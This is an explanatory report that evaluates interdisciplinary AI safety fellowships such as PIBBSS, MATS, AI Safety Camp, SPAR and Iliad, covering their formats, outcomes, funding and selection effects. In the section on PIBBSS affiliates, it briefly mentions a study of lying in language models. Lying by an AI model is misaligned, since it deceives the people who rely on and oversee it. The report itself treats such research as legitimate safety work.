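Teams with higher structural diversity had higher disruption scores in all 19 disciplines. The link was stronger for larger teams, and it held after Peng and colleagues accounted for team size, field, year and the authors' experience. Among computer science papers, they also matched teams from the most diverse quarter with similar teams from the least diverse quarter. The more diverse teams had an average score of 0.06, compared with −0.06 for the less diverse teams.

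This finding, which would be good news for cross-disciplinary projects, relies on the same disruption index and has the same weakness. Peng and colleagues accounted for variables such as the number of words in a paper's title, but not the number of references. The bias could work in either direction. Teams that draw on several communities may cite more work, which would lower their scores and hide part of a real advantage. Or they may cite less because they have less shared literature, which would inflate their scores. Finding out would require comparing the reference lists of diverse and less diverse teams.

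Peng and colleagues also got a positive result with a separate novelty index. Such indexes are commonly based on unusual combinations of journals in a paper's reference list, and a longer list is more likely to contain one. If theirs works this way, it is a useful second measure, but the length of the reference list could still affect the result.

The effect is also modest for a single paper. The main model, which included field and year, explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, so structural diversity poorly predicts which project will succeed. Structural diversity doesn't directly measure what people know, so two engineers from unconnected research groups count as much as an engineer and a biologist.

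The formula also penalises teams for staying together. Once the engineers and psychologists publish their experiment, all seven belong to one group, and their structural diversity falls from 0.29 to 0.14 although they know at least as much as before. A funder who always chose the team with the higher score would break up the partnership after its first paper. But partners from different disciplines tend to work together more easily after a first project, so their second project may be the one most worth funding.

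## The PIBBSS fellowship, from remote work to a shared office

Between 2022 and 2024, the PIBBSS fellowship moved its participants in stages from remote work into a shared office, a change whose effects citation records don't show. The fellowship brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience, biology, law and philosophy into AI safety for about three months, and pairs most of them with a mentor who works on alignment. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship keeps the old name.

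The founders reasoned that people who study brains, ecosystems or markets already know a good deal about intelligent behaviour, and that some of this knowledge may apply to AI. Most fellows are doctoral students or postdocs. Each works on a research project, usually with a mentor, and attends talks and reading groups with the other fellows.

### From two retreats to a London office

PIBBSS's review of its 2022 programme lists 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. The others were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the 12-week fellowship. During the fellowship they worked mostly remotely, with weekly check-ins, a talk roughly every two weeks and two retreats, one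 outside Oxford at the start and one near Prague a few weeks before the end. They received $3,000 a month and help with travel, for example to visit their mentors.

Fellows that year could work remotely or stay in Prague and work from a shared office. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* lists the office among the cohort's main forms of support, but the organisers didn't report how many fellows used it.

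*Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, describes the 2023 programme, which they ran with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows worked remotely for the first half, then spent six weeks together in Prague, where the programme provided an office and accommodation. In 2024 the whole three-month fellowship took place at LISA, a London office used by many AI safety researchers. PIBBSS lists 12 fellows for that year, one of them part-time.

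### Results in each year

The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research. They thought 11 to 15 had learned a significant amount about AI risk, and that the fellowship had made a real difference to 12. It also produced three to five lasting collaborations. But too little of the progress had been written up for other people to read by the end of the summer.

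A reader asked why the review didn't link to the research. The organisers replied that some fellows had submitted papers to journals or conferences, and others were still working or wanted to check first that publishing was safe. A few projects were meant only to inform the mentor's own research. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for checking the estimate of 6 to 10.

Written output improved in 2023, when only one of the 18 fellows submitted no written work. One fellow reported writing most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague, and another reported finding about ten actual or potential new collaborators. A mentor reported learning two theorems that a fellow had proved. Ammann and Nešić selected these comments from an anonymous survey, so they don't show what the programme did for the typical fellow.

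PIBBSS reported that more work was ready to publish in 2024. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. One mentor gave measured praise, calling a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. This comment was more informative than most of the testimonials.

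The feedback also included requests for a closer-knit cohort, more support after the programme and more technical help with experiments. The first request is surprising, because this was the only one of the three cohorts to share an office from start to finish. The organisers had cut the closing retreat to save money, and they later concluded that it had been more valuable than they realised. The London office was also full of interesting people from other organisations, who may have distracted the fellows from one another. One fellow praised "the general atmosphere of having lots of people working intensely", but this did not necessarily help fellows get to know their 11 colleagues well.

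### Why the office can't take all the credit

The organisers believe working in one place helped. Ammann and Nešić wrote that the weeks in Prague contributed significantly to fellows' research and motivation, and fellows in London preferred the office to working from home. But the organisers changed several other things in the same years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared office | Optional | Last six weeks | All three months |
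| Retreats | Two | Two | Opening only |
| Fellows' research experience | Mixed | About three years more on average | Higher again |
| Regular written reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final public symposium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated programme director | No | No | Yes |

Experience alone could explain a good part of the improvement, because a cohort with three more years of experience should produce better work whether it is remote or in a shared office. In 2022 the organisers noticed that fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, and they planned to accept fewer of them.

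The reports are an equally plausible cause. Starting in 2023, fellows wrote one at the beginning, middle and end of the fellowship, describing their goal, their plan, how the result would reduce risk from AI, what was most likely to make the project fail, and their progress so far. Ammann and Nešić credit these reports with increasing the amount and quality of readable research, which had disappointed them in the 2022 cohort. A remote programme could copy the reports with almost no extra work.

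Projects also moved closer to current machine learning. Judging by the published descriptions, about five of the 18 fellows in 2023 studied language models directly, compared with six of 12 in 2024. A publishable result within three months is easier to get from an experiment on an existing model than from a new theory of what it means for a system to have goals.

The 2023 programme allows a comparison of the same people working remotely and then together, but the stage of their projects also changed. Researchers write up in the second half of a project, so they would have had more to show for those weeks in any case. Olson and Olson found that meeting in person helps most with ambiguous work, such as deciding what to study, which would suggest the opposite order. Apart from the opening retreat, the fellows did most of that work online. If one cohort met for the first six weeks and another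 for the last six, comparing their reports would at least show whether the timing matters.

Sharing an office brought the fellows closer to each other, but not necessarily to their mentors. One mentor spent a week in Prague and wished it had been longer. Another was grateful to work with someone outside their own institution. In at least some projects, then, the main partnership between disciplines, that of fellow and mentor, stayed largely remote even while the fellow shared an office with other fellows.

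The organisers also measured success differently each time. They counted good projects themselves in 2022, used quotations in 2023 and reported mentors' scores in 2024. The closest they came to repeating a question was asking whether mentoring had been a good use of time. In 2022, six of the ten mentors who answered said it was a better use of their time than the alternative, and another two said it was equally good. In 2024, a majority again rated it more useful than their usual work. The wording may have changed and the numbers are very small, but these answers show no sign of improvement.

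Finally, the people who judged the programme were also running it and raising money for it, so they had reason to see progress. They published their failures in some detail, which makes their account more credible. Asking outside researchers to score a sample of projects, without telling them which year each project came from, would be a better check. Much of the material is already public.

### From tort law to AI risk

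Gabriel Weil had worked on climate policy and was an assistant professor of law at Touro University when he joined the 2023 cohort. In Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he recalls that the fellowship quickly taught him the technical side of AI risk. He then noticed that people without legal training were discussing whether AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but ignoring existing tort law, which determines when someone must compensate a victim.

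*Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"* summarises the two gaps he found in current law. A victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. This is hard when nobody knows which precaution would have prevented the accident. Courts can also award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, only in very limited circumstances.

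The second gap matters because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. As an invented example, suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment is $10 million, so it has a financial reason to care about just 1% of the risk.

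Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, combined with punitive damages for risks that no insurer could cover. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, explains that people could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. A court could then charge the company for the larger risk it had taken, while the company still existed to pay. Someone would have to estimate that risk, and Weil, a lawyer who had started by learning from the engineers, wrote a second post on how technical safety researchers could help.

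Weil kept working on the project well after the fellowship. In February 2026 he presented the framework, which by then also included insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, at an event announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*, he is now an associate professor, regularly advises legislators and sits on the PIBBSS board. His board seat is a reason to discount his praise for the fellowship somewhat, but his account of what he learned there is specific and fits the work he did next.

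It probably helped that his contribution was a legal argument, which he already knew how to make. He had to understand the risk, but he didn't have to train a model or invent a vocabulary to connect the two fields. A law article also counts as research at a law school, so his work on AI safety helped his career too.

### From biomedical research to the inside of a model

Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow who had been a biomedical researcher, moved further from his original work. He studied sparse autoencoders, which split the activity inside a language model into many "features", each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. Clarke found that these features don't occur independently. Their patterns of co-occurrence were heavy-tailed, meaning that some combinations appeared far more often than the rest. Studying features one at a time is convenient, but it may therefore lead a researcher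 to misread what they do.

He published the work as *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, which is listed on the Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page. The organisers credit his scientific background with making his methods more rigorous. They don't name any idea from biology that led to the result, so it may owe more to his skill as a scientist than to his knowledge of biology. That is still a success for a programme that wants to recruit researchers, but it is weaker evidence that AI safety needs biology in particular.

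### An algorithm that lacked important properties

Martín Soto's 2023 project fell short of its main goal. He worked on updateless decision theory, which is about agents that stick to the plan they would have chosen before learning certain facts. For example, few people will threaten an agent known never to pay blackmailers. If somebody does, paying may look like the better choice, but an updateless agent still refuses because refusing was part of the best plan from the start. Soto studied the "logical" version of the theory, which covers facts the agent learns by calculation, such as the answer to a sum, as well as facts it learns by observation.

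Soto wanted an algorithm with a list of desirable properties, some only roughly defined. He found one that had many of them but lacked some important ones. He also worked out which properties conflict and which combinations are mathematically impossible. If some can't coexist, no algorithm could have them all, and knowing this saves other researchers from trying to find one.

Ammann and Nešić list "significant results in updateless decision theory" among the year's highlights, so they didn't count the project as a failure. That seems fair for theoretical work. But when partial success and an explanation of why full success is impossible both count as good results, it's hard to say what a bad result would look like.

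### Machine learning concepts the fellows lacked

The 2022 review shows most clearly where knowledge failed to transfer between fields. Nine of that year's 18 projects concerned the theory of agents, complex systems, or the nature of minds, and about half of these became promising lines of research. Another five were attempts to apply ideas from fields such as cognitive science and evolutionary biology to "prosaic alignment", the alignment of systems built with current machine learning methods. Their results were more uneven, and mentors were less excited about them. The successful ones mostly came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

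With so few projects, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the organisers' explanation is convincing. A philosopher who studies rational choice can discuss the theory of agents in familiar terms, because the two subjects deal with similar questions. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain deep learning first has to work out which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training. Evolution acts on a population whose members reproduce, while training usually adjusts one model in small steps to reduce its errors. Without knowing how those adjustments work, the biologist can't tell whether "fitness" has a real counterpart in training.

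Evolutionary ideas were easier to apply in Aron Vallinder's 2024 project because it already had a population of individuals to study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes how he and his mentor, Edward Hughes, studied whether norms of cooperation develop in groups of language-model agents that play economic games. In one such game, the public goods game, everyone gains if all players contribute, but each player does better by keeping the money. A major conference on software agents accepted a short version of the work. PIBBSS noted that the project fitted what Vallinder was already doing, so he might have done something similar without the fellowship.

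Methods, like concepts, can fail to transfer between fields. One fellow in 2023 reported that techniques from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of language models, and that some might be no use there at all. This finding is worth publishing because the next neuroscientist to arrive will probably try the same techniques.

After 2022 the organisers planned to teach more machine learning and, for prosaic projects, to prefer fellows with some experience of it. They also considered pairing fellows with junior AI researchers. Preferring experienced applicants is the simplest option, but it partly avoids the problem by choosing people who need less help. It could also exclude the specialists whose knowledge is furthest from what engineers already know. Teaching is limited too, because the six-week reading group is very short compared with the years of conversation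 behind interactional expertise. Pairing each specialist with someone who can run the experiments seems the most promising option for a three-month programme, and the requests for technical help in 2024 suggest that fellows still needed it.

Choosing only projects that are likely to work also has a drawback. PIBBSS acknowledged that its theoretical projects would mostly affect AI safety indirectly, for example by helping researchers predict how future systems behave. The prosaic projects were harder, but a good result could lead to a practical method sooner.

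### Papers, forum posts and academic careers

Most fellows still had to think about their careers in their home fields. In 2022 the organisers found that this reduced the time some of them gave to the fellowship and may have influenced their choice of topic. They also suspected that academic incentives led fellows to aim for full papers when a forum post would have reached other safety researchers sooner. The fellowship lasts only three months, so a fellow who waits to produce a full paper may have nothing finished by September.

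The organisers decided to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting commitments, and to encourage everyone to release unfinished work. But they also recruited more senior academics, who usually have at least as much reason to want papers. By 2024 they were listing "publication-ready research outputs" as an improvement, though they had earlier seen such outputs as part of the problem. The change is reasonable if later fellows could finish papers in time.

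A forum post gets quick criticism from people who already work on AI safety, while a paper can reach the fellow's own discipline and helps the fellow get their next job. A fellow and mentor could plan for both from the start, with a post by the end of the summer and a paper later. The final reports already provide a first draft of the post.

The programme can have an effect on fellows who stay in academia. PrincInt's *Connecting scientists* quotes Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow and now an assistant professor of philosophy, who says the relationships he formed still influence his work. It also quotes Jan Kirchner, who moved from neuroscience to alignment research and now works at Anthropic. PrincInt chose these examples for its own website. Still, Herrmann's case shows that lasting relationships could start in the mostly remote year, though he may have formed them at the retreats.

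### The argument over funding

In September 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) argues that the program supports speculative basic research that other institutions neglect. Some of this research is unlikely to succeed, but it could be critical if standard approaches to alignment fail. He estimated that about half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied, and thought this was the better mixture for the field as a whole. Since MATS and the AI companies already covered applied research, he saw good reason for PIBBSS to concentrate on basic research.

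Kidd's second argument concerned researchers whom MATS calls "Connectors", who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Few employers advertise for such people, yet those who succeed often found organisations. Kidd thought that training one ideally takes 12 to 24 months, while MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. This is a good argument for longer programmes, but a weaker one for the PIBBSS fellowship, which at three months is hardly longer than the basic MATS programme. PIBBSS does, however, also offer some researchers longer affiliate posts.

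Kidd was also impressed by how PIBBSS recruited experienced academics from outside computer science. He named Weil, Soto and Adam Shai as examples. Shai applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics, to the inner workings of models.

Kidd had three reservations. PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract funders but would leave the field without a home for "weird ideas". He hadn't examined how it chose applicants, and he urged it to publish its selection process and invite criticism. He also doubted that his own money would change much, because PIBBSS already had a large budget, so he gave only the minimum the project had asked for. He admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research, so his support rests more on the organisers' judgement and past recruits than on an assessment of the work.

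Ammann, who had stepped down as leader that June, replied that the change of direction was deliberate. The first two years had produced many intriguing theories, but some never led to anything concrete because no experiments guided them. Ammann wanted about 10% to 15% of each cohort to do experimental machine learning and would start to worry above 20%. Half of the 2024 fellows studied language models, which seems far above that range, but some did so in unusual ways. Euan McLean, for instance, proposed experiments to look for signs of consciousness. Kidd's worry therefore seems justified if "mainstream" refers to the systems fellows study, but less so if it refers to their questions.

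Lucas Teixeira, the research director, said that PIBBSS still aimed to develop new concepts without pressure for quick applications. He saw today's models as imperfect stand-ins for future AI, but thought researchers could learn from them by testing their ideas early. A commenter doubted that scientists such as Darwin would have described their work in terms of quick feedback. Teixeira replied that the fellowship would still admit people like that, and that his own taste shouldn't decide the whole portfolio.

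Nešić said that people who knew the programme well read the applications, and candidates then wrote research proposals and interviewed with possible mentors. He said this worked at the current size but would need to become more robust if the fellowship grew. Clem von Stengel, who directed the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should be more open about its choices and admitted that it didn't do this very well. Von Stengel also wanted people outside AI safety to comment. This would be useful because a safety researcher may not notice that a proposal misunderstands evolutionary biology.

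Another commenter challenged the idea that basic research is insurance against bad outcomes, arguing that if AI progress is rapid and dangerous, companies may press on with easier methods and ignore the theory. The commenter later allowed that theory could be valuable for supervising alignment research done by AI systems. The objection shows that somebody also has to turn good theory into a method that developers will use, which is one more reason to want the Connectors Kidd described.

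### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

Larger funders followed. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in 2023. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three further grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025, totaling $1,686,290, about seven times as much. Stipends and housing for 20 fellows would have cost at most about $240,000 at 2025 rates, so most of the money must have gone to other costs, such as staff, offices and travel, or to later cohorts.

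For 2025, PIBBSS planned a separate track, paid for by the Cooperative AI Foundation, for up to six fellows on cooperation between AI systems. It invited game theorists, anthropologists and people who study collective behaviour in animals, among others. It also offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, a cheap way to reach researchers who don't follow AI safety. PIBBSS had supported around 50 fellows before that cohort, and by early 2026 it reported 73 alumni on its website. If both figures cover the same kind of participant, the 2025 cohort had a little over 20 people.

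The organisers' public retrospectives cover only the first three years, so for 2025 and 2026 there is information about the programme's design but no comparable ratings or complaints. PrincInt advertised the summer 2026 fellowship in London with $4,000 a month and help with housing. PIBBSS then announced its first winter cohort, with about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. They receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals at a shared office, and retreats at the beginning and end.

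The Cape Town design restores the closing retreat that the organisers regretted cutting in 2024 and the shared accommodation they had provided in Prague. The organisers evidently think both are worth paying for, and they have seen more of the fellowship than anyone else. But every cohort since 2024 has been planned around working in one place, so future results can't show how a remote cohort with equally experienced fellows and the same written reports would have done.

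## Remote programmes, residencies and long-term posts compared

Unlike PIBBSS, several AI safety programmes still run online. Their results are hard to compare with those of residential programmes because the programmes admit different people and define success differently. Several also exist to turn newcomers from any field into AI safety researchers. A high placement rate may mean that such a programme trains people well, but it is not evidence that engineers and biologists worked well together.

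### Remote teams of newcomers

AI Safety Camp puts people who are curious about the field into small teams, each with a research lead, to work on a project part-time and online. It reported that one edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects from interpretability to copyright litigation.

The fullest evaluation is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024. Arb disclosed that the camp's organisers commissioned the report and could comment before publication, and that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Arb traced 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI only after the camp, not counting papers from the camp project itself. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

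With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone. It is even less certain what the eight would have done without the camp, and their publications can't settle that. The measure also ignores collaboration, so it would not count an experienced AI researcher who met a psychologist at the camp and wrote three papers with her.

Arb converted the result into a price:

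cost per new researcher = cost of the camp / (participants × share who become researchers)

For a camp of 100 people, Arb used costs of $60,000 and $300,000 and shares of 5% and 10%. The four combinations give $6,000, $12,000, $30,000 and $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the two extremes, so it looks more precise than the inputs allow. For comparison, Long-Term Future Fund grants for people retraining in AI safety averaged $53,000 a year, though Arb warns that they support people at a different stage of their careers.

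In Arb's survey, half of the 24 respondents had since been in touch with at least five people from their camp, and two described new collaborations with people they had met there. Remote teams can therefore produce lasting contacts, though the respondents were only a tenth of the camp's 249 alumni and Arb did not ask whether the contacts crossed disciplines. One former participant, who had mainly gained the confidence to do research, guessed that this benefit would be 20 times larger in person. An organiser pointed out that the online format lets academics and software engineers take part without leaving their jobs. That matters for domain experts, since a virologist who runs a laboratory can rarely move to London for three months.

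SPAR, a larger remote programme, pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of part-time research. Kairos, which runs it, reported 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries in autumn 2025, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects the following spring. Later in 2026, SPAR received 6,000 applications and expected to accept over 500 people.

Kairos (2026) identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for them, and staff then checked each case by hand. The figure covers university groups and other schemes as well as SPAR, and Kairos gave no total number of participants, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for SPAR. Even if all 80 had come from SPAR, they would equal only a quarter of the number of mentees in one round. Kairos also mentions papers at leading machine learning conferences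 but gives no rate for those either.

Kairos grew mainly through programmes that were cheap to expand, such as SPAR, but it now considers short in-person workshops the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to work on it full time. It planned six for June to November 2026, each with about 30 people. Few organisations have seen more newcomers, so its opinion deserves some weight. But people who will travel to a workshop about changing careers may already be close to doing so.

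### MATS and the researchers it selects

MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, or work remotely if that suits their mentor. Each receives a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2026), so many of these partnerships last most of a year, which is better than 12 weeks for learning to talk with people from another discipline.

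MATS states that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or team in the field. In one call for applications, MATS limits both figures to people who graduated before 2025, who have had longer to find work. Earlier results can be weaker. Of the fellows who took the extension in spring 2024, MATS found that 17% had no job by December and 22% were studying for a doctorate. Most of these fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

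In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 63% of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. 82% considered their peers a major source of value, compared with 72% for their mentors. The survey didn't record whether the collaborators came from another discipline.

It is also unclear how many fellows come from outside computer science. MATS lists mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies among the backgrounds of successful fellows, but gives no percentages. MATS (2024) reports that 28% of its winter 2023–24 cohort held or were working towards a doctorate, but this figure covers all subjects.

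The admissions process for summer 2026 offers a clue. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), an internal analysis, staff describe how they scored applicants for experimental work on AI models:

score = 0.50 × research skill × relevance + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience matches the projects directly, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical skill combines machine learning, software engineering and mathematics. Suppose a biologist scores 9 out of 10 for research and an engineer scores 7, and both score 6 for technical skill and 8 for soft skills. If the biologist's experience counts as distant, her overall score is 6.0 and the engineer's is 6.8. In practice her technical score would probably be lower too.

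This is a sensible way to find people who can start machine learning experiments quickly, but it makes this track a poor route for domain experts. MATS's policy, governance and theory tracks may suit them better. The programme's overall results are mainly evidence about selecting and training AI safety researchers, some of whom come from other fields.

### A mathematics residency and its successors

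The organisation Iliad aims its programmes at people from mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. It designed a pilot residency for them with PIBBSS, and applications were due in November 2025. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) describes six weeks in London or online, with an established mentor and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Residents would mainly develop a research proposal. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025), the organisers aimed for residents to win philanthropic funding and continue their research afterwards.

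That goal is unusually clear, and checking it would take one email to each resident a year later. The measure is imperfect, since a funder may support a proposal because of the applicant's reputation or reject a good one for lack of money.

By March 2026 Iliad had replaced the pilot with two programmes, described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. The Intensive is a month of teaching on technical alignment. The Fellowship is three months of mentored research, which Iliad considers long enough to produce substantial results. Both are entirely in person. Iliad did not publish a comparison of remote and London residents to explain why it dropped the remote option.

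Separating teaching from research makes sense because PIBBSS found in 2022 that fellows struggled when they lacked the machine learning concepts their projects needed. A mathematician who takes the Intensive first has a month to learn some of those concepts. The Intensive trains newcomers, while the Fellowship is closer to a collaboration between a mathematician and an alignment researcher.

For autumn 2026, Iliad offered London fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing. It then added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11 to 14 weeks, because it expects advanced AI soon and wants people to start quickly. Applications for the first of these closed on 31 August, when the original summer cohort was just finishing, so Iliad expanded before it could know what the first fellows would achieve. The speed may be justified if advanced AI does arrive soon,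 but it gives the organisers little chance to learn from one cohort before planning the next.

### Two disciplines in a summer incubator

The doctoral programme Designing Trustworthy AI in Systems at George Washington University brings together students of systems engineering and computer science. It began with a US National Science Foundation award in 2021. Students stay in their own departments but take shared courses, including a ten-week summer incubator. Wortham, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2024) describe the incubator's first two summers in *Building Interdisciplinarity in Engineering Doctoral Education*.

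The incubator starts with places where people use AI or might use it. At a fire and rescue training site, students looked into a concrete tube beneath a pile of rubble, just wide enough for a crouching person. Back on campus, they sketched what they remembered, mapped everyone involved in a rescue and then added the technology to the map. Some admitted they were uncomfortable building a model that would decide where to send rescuers. The visit gave both disciplines the same specific case to discuss, which is easier than starting from a definition of "trust".

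In the first summer, students chose their own individual projects. Some spent much of the four-week prototyping period deciding what to build. One complained that the incubator left no time for the independent project an adviser expected. For the second summer, the organisers agreed on projects with the advisers months in advance and paired each student with one from the other discipline. Work began quickly and the conflict with advisers eased. For the third summer, the organisers planned a single project for the whole group.

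Wortham and colleagues observe that doctoral students often receive a project without time to work out the right question. By deciding the projects in advance, the change made this more likely. In the study by Lin and colleagues, remote partners were less often involved in conceiving the research, but students in the same room can also lose that role if their advisers take it. A compromise would be to fix the setting and the pairs in advance and give each pair the first week to choose a question.

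An external evaluator concluded that students had become more aware of each other's subjects and had improved at communication and teamwork. Wortham and colleagues give no scores, cohort size or comparison group. Pairing was also one of several changes, since the reading became more focused and the teachers had a year's experience. The two disciplines are closely related branches of engineering, so the same format might work less well for a computer scientist and a psychologist.

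### Affiliates, postdocs and employees

PIBBSS also supports researchers, whom it calls affiliates, for longer than its three-month fellowship. In a fundraising appeal, it listed six affiliates and estimated that another would cost about $50,000 for six months, compared with $30,000 for a three-month fellow. An affiliate therefore costs slightly less per month ($8,300 against $10,000). PIBBSS pairs senior theorists with experienced machine learning engineers, the kind of technical help its 2024 fellows had asked for.

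Adam Shai, one of the affiliates, had spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues used methods from computational mechanics to study how language models internally represent the process that generates their data. He also founded Simplex, an organisation that continues this work. Two other researchers, Dombrowski and Corlouer, started and finished a study of lying in language models during the first affiliate cohort, and a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted it.

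These examples suggest that longer posts can lead to finished work, but PIBBSS chose the examples to attract donors. It also recruits affiliates who are already accomplished. Fernando Rosas, for instance, had published more than 125 journal articles on complex systems and related subjects. If he publishes an excellent paper on AI, the post may have influenced the paper's subject more than its quality. That change of subject would still meet the goal of a programme that wants to bring other disciplines into AI safety.

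A postdoctoral post lasts longer still. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, advertised two-year positions on the mathematics of AI interpretability at CAD $70,000 to $90,000 a year, with mentors from both fields. Applications closed in January 2026, so it is too early for results. Two years is within the range Collins and Evans give for how long fieldworkers typically spend immersed in another field. Mathematics departments also recognise the post's title and institution, which should reduce the career risk.

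Specialists can also work directly for an AI company, as OpenAI planned in 2019 when it announced full-time jobs for social scientists. The announcement shows that OpenAI intended to hire, but not how many people took the jobs or what they produced. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who wrote it, both later left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind and then to the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Askell, a philosopher by training, went to Anthropic. A collaboration that depends on one or two enthusiasts can lose them even when the posts are permanent.

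Governments also employ such specialists. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS with a background in political theory and philosophy of science, became a technical specialist on a safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An outside organisation can also employ the specialists, as Active Site did for the laboratory trial with beginners. Its staff could publish a result that a company's own employees might have had to keep internal.

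A company that employs a biologist can give her daily contact with engineers and access to unreleased models. It can also decide what she studies and whether she may publish. Unsuccessful or confidential projects seldom become public, so a list of good papers by company specialists would not show how often the arrangement works.

### The arrangements side by side

A dagger marks programmes that mainly train newcomers and don't set out to join disciplines.

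| Arrangement | Time together | Length | Who sets the question | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp† | Online, part-time | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the research lead | Commissioned study of 101 participants | Unknown what they would have done otherwise |
| SPAR† | Online, part-time | Three months | Mostly the mentor | Placements counted by Kairos | No separate success rate |
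| MATS† | Mostly a shared office | 12 weeks, often with 6–12 more months | Fellow and mentor | Its own surveys and job figures | Highly selective |
| Iliad Fellowship | Shared office | 11–14 weeks | Fellow and mentor | Programme descriptions | No outcomes yet |
| Summer incubator | Shared sessions on campus | Ten weeks within a doctorate | Students at first, then mainly staff | External evaluator's verbal summary | No comparison group |
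| PIBBSS affiliate post | Varies, with regular retreats | Six months or more | Affiliate, guided by PIBBSS | Selected papers and careers | Affiliates were already accomplished |
| Fields Institute postdoc | At a research institute | Two years | Postdoc, within set topics | Job advertisement | No outcomes yet |
| Post at a company or agency | Usually daily | Open-ended | Usually the employer | Individual cases | Failures stay private |

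ARENA is a residential course of four to five weeks that teaches technical skills for AI safety. It reported that 4 of 33 participants moved straight into AI safety jobs and another 24 were actively looking for one. These figures help a funder decide whether to pay for courses, but not whether to put researchers from different disciplines in the same office.

### How strong applicants make a programme look effective

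A programme that doesn't help its participants can still have excellent results if it admits people who would have succeeded anyway. Suppose strong applicants have a 60% chance of finding an AI safety job within two years without help, and other applicants have a 10% chance. A selective residency admits 90 strong applicants and 10 others, while a less selective remote programme admits 30 strong applicants and 70 others.

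| | Jobs without the programme | Jobs added by the programme | Jobs in the annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency, 100 people | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Remote programme, 100 people | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The residency reports a success rate of 60% and the remote programme 40%, but the remote programme helped three times as many people. A funder who compared only the success rates would wrongly choose the residency.

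Programmes differ in how selective they are. One commenter on Arb's evaluation recalled that AI Safety Camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018. MATS admitted 15% in winter 2023–24 and made offers to about 5% in summer 2026. SPAR's latest round would admit a little over 8%, so a remote programme can now be selective too, although Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weak. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) records 878 applications for one cohort and 2,210 three rounds later. If places grow more slowly than applications, a programme becomes more selective, and later cohorts may do better even if the programme itself stays the same.

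MATS's own data suggest that success is partly predictable before a fellowship begins. Its staff built a model to predict which fellows would later publish, using application details such as coding scores and education. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model ranked the published fellow higher 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it, and the smallest cohort had only 21 people. But these fellows had all passed a demanding selection, and publication might be easier to predict among all applicants, who differ much more.

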